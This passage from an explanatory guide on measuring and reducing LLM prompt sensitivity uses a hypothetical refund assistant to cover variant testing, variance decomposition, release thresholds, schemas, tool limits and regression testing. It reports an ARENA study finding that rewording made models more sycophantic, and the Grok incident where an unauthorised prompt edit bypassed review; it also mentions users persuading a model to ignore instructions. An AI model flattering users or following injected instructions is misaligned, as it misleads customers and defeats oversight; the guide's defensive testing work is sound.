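| Template ensemble | Averages the answer probabilities from several layouts | 4 of 8 | Needs a run for every layout, and lowered accuracy |

Batch calibration also raised average accuracy on all eight models and needs almost no extra computing. It looks at a batch of cases together and adjusts the score of each possible answer y to a case x:

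corrected score = log p(y | x) − average of log p(y | x) over the batch

If a layout makes the model lean towards REFUND on every request, the subtraction removes the lean. The trouble is that the method cannot distinguish a bias from a true pattern. Suppose most of the shop's customers are entitled to refunds, and the batch averages correspond to probabilities of 0.80 for REFUND and 0.10 for DECLINE. The kettle case has probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so REFUND gets 0.55 / 0.80 ≈ 0.7 and DECLINE gets 0.40 / 0.10 = 4. The correction turns a right answer into a wrong one because other customers deserved refunds. (The numbers are invented.)

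Seleznyov and colleagues saw this weakness when they changed the test sets so that one answer was correct 90% of the time. Batch calibration declined more than any other method and fell below the ordinary prompt in their ranking. A third method penalised answers that changed when random tokens in the prompt changed. It had the worst average rank in both settings and required several runs per case.

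All of these methods need the model's answer probabilities, which commercial providers do not always supply. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the researchers therefore used a simpler form of the ensemble, running each case under several layouts and taking the most common answer. This reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. The average spread fell from 3.2 points to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with accuracy almost unchanged. Voting avoided the loss of accuracy because a very poor layout, which can distort an average, gets only one vote.

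*Beyond Magic Words* (2026) presents a way to search for a prompt that keeps working when someone rewords it. The paper argues that automatic prompt searches usually look for the single highest score and so can settle on a wording whose close paraphrases do badly. Its own search also takes the paraphrases into account and needs no access to the model's parameters. A prompt found this way would suit the shop if several employees edit the instructions. If nobody is going to edit them, how well the exact wording works matters more than how well its paraphrases do.

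Voting is the easiest of these remedies for the shop to adopt, but using five wordings requires five runs for every customer. The benefit depends on how well the prompt already works. If each run has an independent 90% chance of being right, a majority of five is right about 99% of the time. With the kettle prompt's original 55%, voting raises accuracy to only 59%. If rewording has cut the chance to 45%, voting lowers it further, to 41%. The real gains would probably be smaller, since different wordings of the same case tend to fail together.

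## How to build prompt variants and measure their effect

A published spread or flip rate comes from someone else's prompt, model and test cases, so the shop has to measure its own. It needs real requests for which the correct decisions are known, several wordings of its prompt, and enough runs to distinguish the effect of wording from chance.

### Collecting cases

The shop should start with real customer messages. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, because testers care about performance on questions they have not seen yet. For the shop, that population is next month's requests. A random draw of 300 recent messages would represent it reasonably well, but would contain few oddities such as the man asking about his sister's order. The shop can deliberately collect more of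 those but should report them separately, because mixing them into the random sample would make the average look worse than customers' real experience.

Someone who knows the policy then writes down the right decision for each message before seeing the model's output. If two people disagree about a case, the policy is probably unclear, and no prompt can fix that. Finally, the shop sets aside 100 of the 300 cases as a held-out set, which nobody looks at while writing or choosing prompts.

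### Writing the variants

| Kind of variant | Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | System prompt | "Choose HUMAN when the policy does not settle the case" becomes "If the policy leaves a case open, choose HUMAN" |
| Format | Returns policy | The rules appear as a bulleted list |
| Order | Whole prompt | The policy comes before the example |
| Typing errors | Customer's message | "I opend my kettle (order 4471) and it leeks from the base" |
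| Tone | Customer's message | "This is ridiculous. I opened my kettle (order 4471) and it leaks from the base. I want my money back." |

Each variant should contain only one kind of change, or the shop won't know which change mattered. The shop should also keep the results for its own text separate from the results for customers' messages.

The strength of a change matters as well as its kind. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell further as they added more typing errors or padding, so the shop should count the errors in its real messages and add errors to its variants at the same rate.

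A language model can write the variants if it is given tight limits. When Kostić and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B substitute synonyms, they told it to leave specialist terms alone and list every word it replaced. To change sentence structure, they first used a grammar parser to find sentences suited to each change. For example, they made a sentence passive only if it had a direct object and its main verb was not "have". The shop could likewise tell the model to leave "unopened", "faulty", "delivery" and the three decision words alone, then use the list of replacements to check each variant quickly.

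*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends six to ten paraphrases, because fewer give a poor estimate of how much wording matters. In its worked example with simulated data, four wordings gave an estimate of 0.053 for the variance between wordings, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

### Checking that the right answer survives

Near-synonyms can change a meaning without looking wrong. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which mean the same only if the club was a nightclub. In the shop's policy, replacing "unopened" with "unused" would let a customer return a frying pan they had unboxed but never cooked with. Replacing "within 30 days of delivery" with "within a month of purchase" would change both the start and the length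 of the return window.

Annotators for Romanou and colleagues checked whether each change to a question had removed or altered anything needed to reach the original answer. If it had, they recorded whether the cause was a negation or logical word, a mathematical symbol, or a scientific term. Deleting even a small word such as "of" or "to" sometimes made a relation between quantities ambiguous. The shop's checkers should look hardest at negations, numbers, dates and the terms that the policy depends on.

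Kishore advises having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects data. One good way is to give each checker a variant and a set of cases, without the original prompt, and ask for the right decisions. If any decision differs from the one the original prompt calls for, the variant fails. The shop should also include a few variants that it has broken on purpose, such as the "unused" version, to catch checkers who aren't reading closely enough. Romanou and colleagues did something similar when people rated the quality of paraphrases, making about 5% of the sample deliberately poor.

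Researchers disagree about whether a variant may change the answer format. Kishore includes the format among the features to vary. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires all variants to keep the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, and one of its tests shows why. On the MMLU questions, average accuracy under four wordings ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the overall score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies broke off before reaching an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the uncertainty to 70%. The shop should therefore keep the "Decision:" line in every variant and treat any change to it as a separate experiment.

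### Running the variants and reporting the results

The shop runs every variant on every case several times, using the model version and settings that customers will get. It should alternate between variants instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that a busy server or an unannounced model update affects them all about equally. A variant's pass rate on a case is the share of runs that give the right decision, and its accuracy is the average of its pass rates across all cases.

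Suppose you run each case five times, and the original system prompt scores 91% while four variants score 92%, 90%, 91% and 84%. The mean of the five scores is 89.6%, the lowest is 84%, and the spread is 8 points. The lowest-scoring variant moves the policy above the example, a harmless-looking edit that lowers the score by 7 points. You would miss this drop if you looked only at the mean.

The shop should also report how often individual cases flip, because gains and losses can cancel out in the averages. Suppose a case has a pass rate of p under one wording and q under another. If the shop compares one run of each:

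chance of a flip = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs of the same wording can also disagree, with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the wording's pass rate. If the kettle case passes 90% of the time under one wording and 50% under another, the chance of a flip, where one wording passes and the other fails, is 50%. But reruns disagree 18% of the time under the first wording and 50% under the second, an average of 34%. The change in wording accounts for only the remaining 16 percentage points, which is (p − q)², where p and q are the two pass rates. A flip rate therefore means little without the rate of disagreement between identical runs.

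### Splitting the variation into three parts

The two-part formula behind the brittleness score of Romanou and colleagues combines the effects of wording and chance. Their appendix also derives a three-part version that separates them. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let D stand for the case, P for the wording and R for the run:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_D,P[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

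The three terms measure different things:

- how much the average pass rate varies between cases, because some are harder than others;
- how much the pass rate for a single case varies between wordings, averaged over the cases;
- how much the result varies between runs of the same case with the same wording, which is sampling noise.

In the kettle case, the two wordings' pass rates, 0.9 and 0.5, average 0.7. A result that is right 70% of the time has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each wording's pass rate is 0.2 from the average, so wording contributes 0.2² = 0.04 of this variance. Sampling contributes the other 0.17, which is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5. Chance therefore accounts for more than four fifths of the variance, even though the wording has a very large effect.

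With only one case, nothing can vary between cases. The table adds an easy case that the model always gets right.

| | Kettle case | Easy case | Both cases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with the first wording | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Pass rate with the second wording | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Variance between cases | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Variance from wording | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Variance from sampling | 0.17 | 0 | 0.085 |
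| Total variance | 0.21 | 0 | 0.1275 |

A single run per wording cannot separate the last two sources of variation. The two runs of the kettle case disagree half the time, but so do two runs of a case that passes 50% of the time under both wordings, where the wording has no effect. Over many cases like the kettle, a tester would notice that the first wording usually wins. But if each wording is better on about half of the cases, neither wins more often overall, and the tester can't distinguish real effects of wording from noise.

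Running each wording several times reduces the noise in the observed pass rates but doesn't eliminate it. With five runs per wording, putting the kettle's observed rates straight into the formula would give about 0.057 for wording on average, not 0.04. Standard statistical software corrects for this by fitting a mixed model, which estimates all the sources of variation together. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends this family of models for analysing benchmark results.

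### Dividing a budget between cases, wordings and repeats

Once a small pilot has given rough values for the parts, the shop can work out where further runs would help most. It first has to divide the wording part in two. A wording may be worse on nearly every case, or it may help on some and hurt on others. With N cases, V wordings and R runs of each combination, Messing's formula for the uncertainty in the average score simplifies, for one model and one scoring rule, to:

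Var(average) = σ²_case / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_case×wording / (N × V) + σ²_run / (N × V × R)

Here σ²_wording is the variance from some wordings being better or worse across all cases, and σ²_case×wording is the variance from wording effects that differ between cases. Adding cases doesn't shrink the σ²_wording term, so a tester who uses one wording and thousands of cases can become very confident in a score that applies only to that wording. Messing demonstrated this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Three model judges scored each match under five wordings of their instructions. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

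Repeating the same prompt is usually the least useful way to use extra runs when estimating a single average. In Kishore's simulation, model judges rated how appropriate students' written requests were, and reruns of the same judge and wording agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once other acceptable wordings and models counted as sources of error. Running one wording five times raised it to 0.78, while running four wordings once each raised it to 0.84. Kishore chose the variances, so the simulation illustrates the arithmetic but gives no evidence about real models. Messing found a similar pattern with real MMLU answers. For the same number of runs, a design that repeated every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as one that used the pilot to choose between adding questions and adding wordings.

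The balance depends on the task, so the pilot matters. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between runs of the same model accounted for about 11% of the variation in how original its ideas were, but 34% of the variation in how many ideas it produced.

Miller gives a rule for deciding when to stop repeating. Running each case K times divides the sampling part by K, so further repeats are wasted once that part is small compared with the variation between cases. Suppose the pass rates of the cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then:

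variance with K runs = variance with one run × (1 + 2/K) / 3

Running each case twice cuts the variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of cases takes the same number of runs as running each case twice, but cuts the variance by half. The shop should prefer new cases if it can label them quickly, but repeats may be better if each new case takes an employee ten minutes to label.

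Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to remove noise, on models that still allow it. If pass rates on true-or-false questions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature 0 would turn every rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. This would remove the noise but triple the variance between cases, from 1/12 to 1/4. The tester would also be measuring a setting that customers may never encounter.

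### Comparing two prompts on the same cases

Suppose the shop has rewritten its prompt and runs the old and new versions once each on its 200 working cases. The old prompt gets 170 right and the new one gets 178. The new prompt fixes 14 cases that the old one got wrong but fails on 6 that the old one got right, a net gain of 8 cases, or 4 percentage points.

To see how uncertain that gain is, the shop gives each case a difference of +1 if the new prompt fixes it, −1 if the new prompt breaks it and 0 otherwise. With n cases:

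standard error = √{[(fixed + broken) / n − ((fixed − broken) / n)²] / n}

= √{[20/200 − (8/200)²] / 200} ≈ 0.022

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the gain is 4 points plus or minus roughly 4.3. The new prompt could be 8 points better or very slightly worse. McNemar's test, which Kostić and colleagues used to compare scores before and after rewording, uses only the cases whose result changed. If each of the 20 changes were equally likely to be a fix or a break, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time. The new prompt is probably better, but the test does not establish that it is. If fixes and breaks kept occurring at the same rates, testing 800 cases would reduce the margin to about 2.2 points.

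Testing both prompts on the same cases greatly reduces the margin of error. If the shop had used a separate set of 200 cases for each prompt, the margin for the same two scores would be about 6.6 points, because one set might happen to contain easier requests.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that repeated runs help much more when models are compared problem by problem. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, so the scores of two typical models would need to differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models this way lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

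Repeats can help more when the shop compares two prompts than when it estimates the accuracy of one, so the advice to run few repeats applies to the single-prompt estimate. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from some cases being harder than others, and repeats cannot change that. When the shop compares two prompts on the same cases, the difficulty largely cancels out, and much of the remaining uncertainty is sampling noise, which repeats reduce. If all 20 changes in the shop's test came from sampling noise, running each prompt five times would shrink the margin from 4.3 points to about 1.9. Repeats would not shrink it at all if the model always gave the same decision to the same prompt.

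The shop can estimate how many of the changes are noise by running the old prompt twice and comparing the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. If two runs of the old prompt produce nine apparent fixes and eight apparent breaks, most of the 20 changes attributed to the new prompt are probably noise too.

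The formula for the standard error also assumes that the cases are independent. If 40 customer messages are each written in five versions, the 200 resulting cases are not independent, because a hard message tends to fail in every version. If the five versions always passed or failed together, the true margin would be √5, or about 2.2, times as wide as the one the formula gives. Miller found a threefold difference between the two margins on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument* deals with this by resampling whole questions, with all their versions, instead of individual paraphrases. The shop can resample whole messages in the same way.

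### Why the best of ten prompts looks too good

Many developers write a batch of prompts and keep the one with the highest score. The winner usually deserves some of its lead, but it has also had the most luck. Messing gives the expected inflation for K equally good candidates:

inflation = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

The Zs are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single score. For ten candidates, the expected maximum is about 1.54. Suppose the shop's ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 85%, and any two disagree by chance on 10% of the 200 cases. The part of the noise that differs from prompt to prompt then has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the top-scoring prompt will score about 2.4 points too high on average. If the prompt with the 4-point gain was the best of ten attempts, more than half of that gain could be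 luck. Similarly, the worst variant in a sensitivity test is likely to have a score that is too low.

The shop chooses a winner on the 200 working cases, then runs the winner and the old prompt on the 100 held-out cases. The luck that helped the winner on the first set does not carry over to the second. But if the shop dislikes the result, edits the prompt and tries again on the same 100 cases, it has started selecting on them too, and they protect less against luck with each reuse.

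Picking the top scorer also inflates scores on public leaderboards. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best result. If one model judge and one prompt wording replaced the human voters, picking the best of 27 equally good versions would add about 56 points to the winner's rating. Averaging over five wordings and three judges would reduce that to 32.

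#### How often the winner changes

Du, Liang and colleagues measured how often changing the sample of test cases changes which prompt ranks first (*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, June 2026). They wrote 20 prompts for the mathematical word problems in GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, varying the phrasing, the guidance on reasoning and the output rules. They ranked the prompts on five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions, using three small open models.

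The overall rankings were often fairly similar across samples, but the top prompt usually changed. With Phi-3 mini and 200 GSM8K questions, the average correlation between rankings was 0.91, yet three different prompts came first in the five samples. With Mistral 7B and 200 MMLU questions, every sample had a different winner. In 15 of the 18 combinations of model, test and sample size, the most frequent winner came first in only two or three of the five samples. The models always output the most probable token, so this variation came from the choice of questions. Sampling answers randomly would have added more.

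Du and colleagues explain that a test reliably identifies bad prompts but struggles to rank good ones with similar scores. This limitation matters little, because choosing the second-best of two nearly equal prompts barely reduces performance. But such a test doesn't show that the winning phrase is especially effective.

They also tried a more cautious way of choosing. It subtracts a penalty from each prompt's average score if the score varies a lot between samples:

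cautious score = average − z × (standard deviation / √number of samples)

With z set to 1 and five samples, a prompt that averages 90% with a standard deviation of 6 points scores 87.3%. A prompt that averages 89% with a standard deviation of 2 points scores 88.1%, so it ranks higher.

Du and colleagues tested this by choosing a prompt on four samples and scoring it on the fifth. They conclude that the cautious score helps in noisy conditions. With Qwen2.5 7B and 50 GSM8K questions, it raised accuracy from 22.8% to 31.2%. But it beat the plain average in only 6 of the 18 combinations, did worse in 4 and matched it in 8. Most differences were small compared with the variation between samples. Qwen's accuracy of around 30% is also oddly low for school-level problems, so some of the prompts may have differed mainly in how well the software could read the answers.

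### Estimating a hundred wordings from a few hundred runs

Testing 100 wordings on 200 cases takes 20,000 runs even without repeats. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, present a method called PromptEval that runs only a small fraction of the combinations and estimates the rest. It works in four steps:

1. Choose combinations at random, but balance them so that every wording and every case gets about the same number of runs.
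2. Use the results to estimate a quality θ for each wording and a difficulty β for each case.
3. Predict the result for every combination that did not run.
4. Average the real and predicted results for each wording, which gives an estimated accuracy for all 100.

The prediction uses a formula from educational testing, where it relates a student's ability to the difficulty of a question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

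A wording with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of being correct on a case with β = 0 and a 27% chance on a harder case with β = 2. For a wording with θ = 0, the chances are 50% and 12%. The model accounts for difficulty, so a wording isn't rated lower just because it was tested on a few hard cases. More elaborate versions also use features of the wording, such as the number of line breaks, so that results for one wording help estimate the performance of similar ones.

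The method outputs a distribution of accuracies. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what someone unfamiliar with prompting might get. On MMLU, the method accurately estimated these percentiles across 100 templates using only as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full. Across their three benchmarks, it needed the equivalent of two to four full tests. Estimating the median took the fewest runs, and estimating the extremes took more. For the shop, two full tests would mean 400 runs, or four for each wording and two for each case.

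PromptEval's formula cannot represent a wording that helps on one request and hurts on another, because a wording with a higher θ has a better chance of success on every case. Meincke and colleagues found that pattern with "please". PromptEval can still estimate average accuracy well when such effects cancel out, but it cannot identify the individual requests whose outcomes change. The shop could use it to estimate how far accuracy might fall after a plausible edit to the system prompt, then run the full procedure on a handful of wordings to see which customers would be affected.

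Maia Polo and colleagues also collected complete results for 15 open models on MMLU. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points, but averaging over all 57 subjects made this gap much smaller. A large, varied test set can therefore make a prompt look more stable than it is for any one type of request.

### A real design with too few cases

In July 2026, participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, spent five days testing whether rewording a prompt changes how honest, persuasive or sycophantic (too ready to agree with users) a model appears. GPT-4o mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, with changes such as different formatting, typing errors, a different tone or hypothetical framing. The participants tested 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8. They ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and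 used models to score the replies. The final set of tests cost about $80.

Including 20 unchanged runs was a good decision because they showed how much each model's score varied when nothing had changed. In the sycophancy test, the variations moved almost all the models' scores by more than this normal variation. The evidence was less clear for honesty and persuasion. Few variations had a consistent effect across models and tests, and the scores of more capable models were not generally more stable.

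The main weakness was the number of base prompts, with only two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. If every model received every variation, each one produced:

7 × (20 + 26 × 4) = 868 replies

All of that data comes from only seven requests. Suppose the effect of an angrier tone on a model's honesty score varies across requests with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average effect over two requests then has a standard error of 14 points, however often the testers repeat them. With 50 requests, it would be less than 3 points. Two requests are also too few to estimate how much the effect varies, so the participants could not tell whether a change in the honesty score reflected the tone or a peculiarity of one of the two prompts.

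Running each variation only four times added more noise. When a yes-or-no score is near 50%, the difference between one variation of one base prompt and the 20 unchanged runs has a 95% margin of error of about 54 percentage points. Many of the models had scores so close to 0 or 1 that a variation could barely move them any closer to that limit.

Presenting a request as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones. This was the clearest pattern, but the participants worried that they were cherry-picking. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 average effects would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The link with capability also depended largely on a few weak Llama models. Hypothetical framing may not be a wording variant, since a person could reasonably answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one.

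The same 868 runs could have covered 62 base prompts, or about 20 for each of the three tests. Each base prompt would need 14 runs, with two for each of five variations (one of each kind) and four for the unchanged prompt. The participants would have learned less about any single request, but they could have checked whether an effect on one request also appeared on the others.

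## What to check before release and after

After testing its prompt, the shop has to decide whether the assistant is ready to handle customers' money. The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error does, so scores that are good enough for release at one business could be too low at another.

### Setting limits before testing

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from a Singapore government agency, recommends choosing thresholds before testing so that nobody moves them to suit the results. An organisation can still adjust a threshold afterwards but should document the change and the evidence for it. The guide also warns that an application with 99% accuracy may pass even if the other 1% of its answers are dangerous. The shop therefore needs separate limits for average quality, quality with the worst-performing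 wording, and failures that must never happen.

For average quality, the shop can compare the assistant with the employees who decide returns now. The assistant saves money overall if:

assistant's error rate < employees' error rate + (saving per request / cost of an error)

Suppose employees get 3% of decisions wrong and the assistant saves $3 of staff time per request. (All the shop's figures in this section are invented.) If a wrong decision costs $30, the assistant's error rate can be as high as 13%. If a wrong decision costs $600, as it might for an espresso machine, the limit falls to 3.5%. As errors become more expensive, the saving in staff time offsets fewer of them, so the limit approaches the employees' error rate.

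The cost of an error has to include the customer's losses. A shop that counted only its own losses would try to prevent undeserved refunds but tolerate undeserved refusals, which save it money. The shop should also allow for the size of its sample. To be confident that accuracy is at least 87%, it should require the lower end of the 95% interval, not just the score, to reach 87%.

The shop controls the wording of its system prompt, so a low score for one variant is a reason to forbid untested edits but need not delay the release. It can't control how customers write, so the 87% limit should apply to each kind of customer message. If the assistant gets 20% of angry messages wrong, for example, employees should handle those messages, however good the overall average is. For this limit the shop can use the score itself, because the lowest of several scores is usually too pessimistic already.

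Some failures, such as refunding a stranger's order or revealing a customer's address, are unacceptable at any rate. IMDA calls such limits "hard-gates". Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines a hard gate with an average. By default, 95% of an application's responses must be safe, but a single failure involving harmful specialised advice requires investigation whatever the overall score.

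Refund errors deserve particular attention. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 leading models. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. A model judge identified the violations, so the count may contain some errors.

### What 300 tests without a failure can establish

Suppose the shop tests 300 requests and never sees the assistant refund a stranger's order. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

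(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 independent runs, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of runs. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or about 2.996, rounded up. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A rate below 1% may still be too high. If the shop receives 2,000 requests a month, it could mean almost 20 failures. The rule also has conditions that testers can easily break:

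- **Independence.** Repeats of one message don't count as separate tests. If the 300 runs are 60 messages run five times each, the limit could be as high as about 5%.
- **Similar inputs.** If only 10 of the 300 messages concern lost parcels, the failure rate on lost parcels could be as high as 26%. If all 300 are polite and correctly spelled, the result may not hold for angry or misspelled messages.
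- **Fresh cases.** If the shop changes the prompt after a failure, it needs 300 new requests, because reuse weakens these tests just as it weakens a held-out set.

IMDA suggests at least 30–50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common problems, but 50 clean results leave room for a failure rate of about 6%. Rare failures need far more tests:

number of runs = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

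The shop would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. IMDA's guide gives roughly 10,000 prompts for detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, but the formula gives about 92,000. At that failure rate, a tester running 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of seeing even one failure. The shop can't run enough tests to be nearly certain, so it should make the worst failures impossible by other means.

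### Guarantees that belong outside the prompt

An instruction in a prompt makes a behaviour more likely, while ordinary software can enforce it.

#### Output schemas

The first guarantee to move is the format of the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic let developers supply a schema, a formal description of the permitted output, with each request. The shop's schema could require a message to the customer and a decision of REFUND, DECLINE or HUMAN. As the model writes, the provider's software excludes every token that would break the schema and samples from the rest. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls this grammar-constrained sampling.

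Prompting alone is less dependable. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that even careful prompts can lead to missing fields and text that software can't read. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* says that developers who use a schema don't need "strongly worded prompts" to get consistent formatting, so the shop can drop any capitals and MUSTs it added to protect the "Decision:" line.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported in 2024 that a new GPT-4o model using Structured Outputs matched complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with under 40% for an older GPT-4 model. Schema enforcement may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand schemas.

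A schema guarantees the form of an answer but not its truth. DECLINE satisfies the shop's schema even when the customer is owed a refund. Enforcing the schema could even change the decision. For simplicity, suppose each answer is one token, and the model would write "full refund" with a probability of 0.50, DECLINE with 0.30, REFUND with 0.15 and HUMAN with 0.05. Excluding "full refund" and rescaling the rest gives 0.60 for DECLINE, 0.30 for REFUND and 0.10 for HUMAN. If the customer is owed a refund, the most likely answer has changed from a correct one in the wrong format to an incorrect one. Training on schemas should make this rare, but the shop should measure accuracy again after adding a schema.

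OpenAI also lists cases in which a schema doesn't produce a usable answer. The model may refuse a request for safety reasons, or reach its length limit before finishing. If a message has nothing to do with the schema, the model may invent values to fill the fields. The shop's software should send refusals and unfinished replies to an employee, and the prompt should tell the model to choose HUMAN when a message isn't about a return.

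#### Code checks and tool limits

Code can also handle the parts of the decision that need no judgement. The model could report only whether the customer describes a fault and whether the item is unopened. The shop's software would then look up the delivery date and apply the 30-day or 60-day limit. In the kettle case, the model would report a fault, the software would find that 40 days had passed, and the result would be REFUND. A change of wording could still make the model misread the message, but could no longer make it apply the wrong time limit.

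Tools need their own limits. Anthropic's strict mode guarantees that a tool receives inputs in the right form, such as an order number written as text, but it doesn't check whether the customer owns that order. The shop's software has to enforce ownership by returning only the signed-in customer's orders, even if someone persuades the model to ignore its instructions.

| Requirement | What enforces it | What can still go wrong |
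|---|---|---|
| The decision is one of three words | Schema | The model chooses the wrong word |
| The request is within the time limit | Code that compares the dates | The model misses the customer's description of a fault |
| Customers get refunds only for their own orders | Access rules on the lookup and refund tools | Someone signs in with a stolen password |
| A refund never exceeds the price paid | A cap in the refund tool | The model selects the wrong item in an order |
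| An employee decides unclear cases | The prompt | The model treats an unclear case as clear |

The last requirement has to stay in the prompt, because recognising an unclear case takes judgement. The shop should concentrate its wording tests there.

### Rerunning the tests after a change

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases to find behaviour that has got worse. OpenAI recommends using a fixed, dated version of a model in production, because versions within the same family can give different results. It also tells developers to store prompts in their application's code, so that prompt changes go through the same review and tests as other code changes.

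Even if it pins the model version, the shop should rerun the test set whenever it changes the prompt, a tool or a document that the software retrieves.

| What changed | What to watch for |
|---|---|
| System prompt | A new instruction that helps one kind of request and harms another |
| Model version or settings | Requirements that the old model met without being told |
| Tool | A lookup that returns a date where it used to return a number of days |
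| Returns policy | Cases whose correct answer has changed |

After a policy change, someone has to update the expected answers before the rerun, or the test will record correct decisions as failures.

IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after significant changes, including those to the model or the system prompt. It suggests running a smaller selection for scheduled reviews when little has changed. It also recommends updating the tests when user feedback reveals something they don't cover. When a customer complains about a wrong decision, the shop should remove the personal details from the message and add it to the test set in the customer's own words, with the right decision. The shop should score these cases separately, since they were chosen because the assistant got them wrong.

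The shop should also release changes in stages, but a small stage limits harm better than it measures quality. At 500 requests a week, giving the new prompt to 5% of customers for a week covers only 25 requests. Even if none of them goes wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 11%. But if the true failure rate is 10%, the shop makes two or three wrong decisions that week instead of 50.

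### Two prompt changes that went wrong

#### Claude Code's word limits

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added word limits to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the aim was to make the new Opus 4.7 model less wordy, and weeks of internal testing before the release had shown no decline.

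While investigating users' complaints about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic would have caught the problem if it had used the broader test set before the release. The number of cases matters as well as their variety. Suppose a new prompt changes the result on 10% of the shop's cases and lowers accuracy by three percentage points. A test on 200 cases would find a statistically significant drop only about a quarter of the time. To find it 80% of the time, the shop would need about 860 cases.

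Two earlier changes had also made Claude Code worse. One lowered the default reasoning effort, and the other contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it plans to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable.

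#### Grok's unauthorised prompt

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement. xAI said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

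xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for a controversy over Grok's behaviour that February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

The change that caused the May incident bypassed review, so more test cases would not have prevented it. A deployment system that rejects any prompt without a recorded approval and a passed test would have blocked the change, provided that no single employee could override it. Automatic checks on the live chatbot could have caught the problem soon after release. If only one reply in five contained the political material, 20 ordinary questions would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one such reply.

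### What official guidance asks about wording

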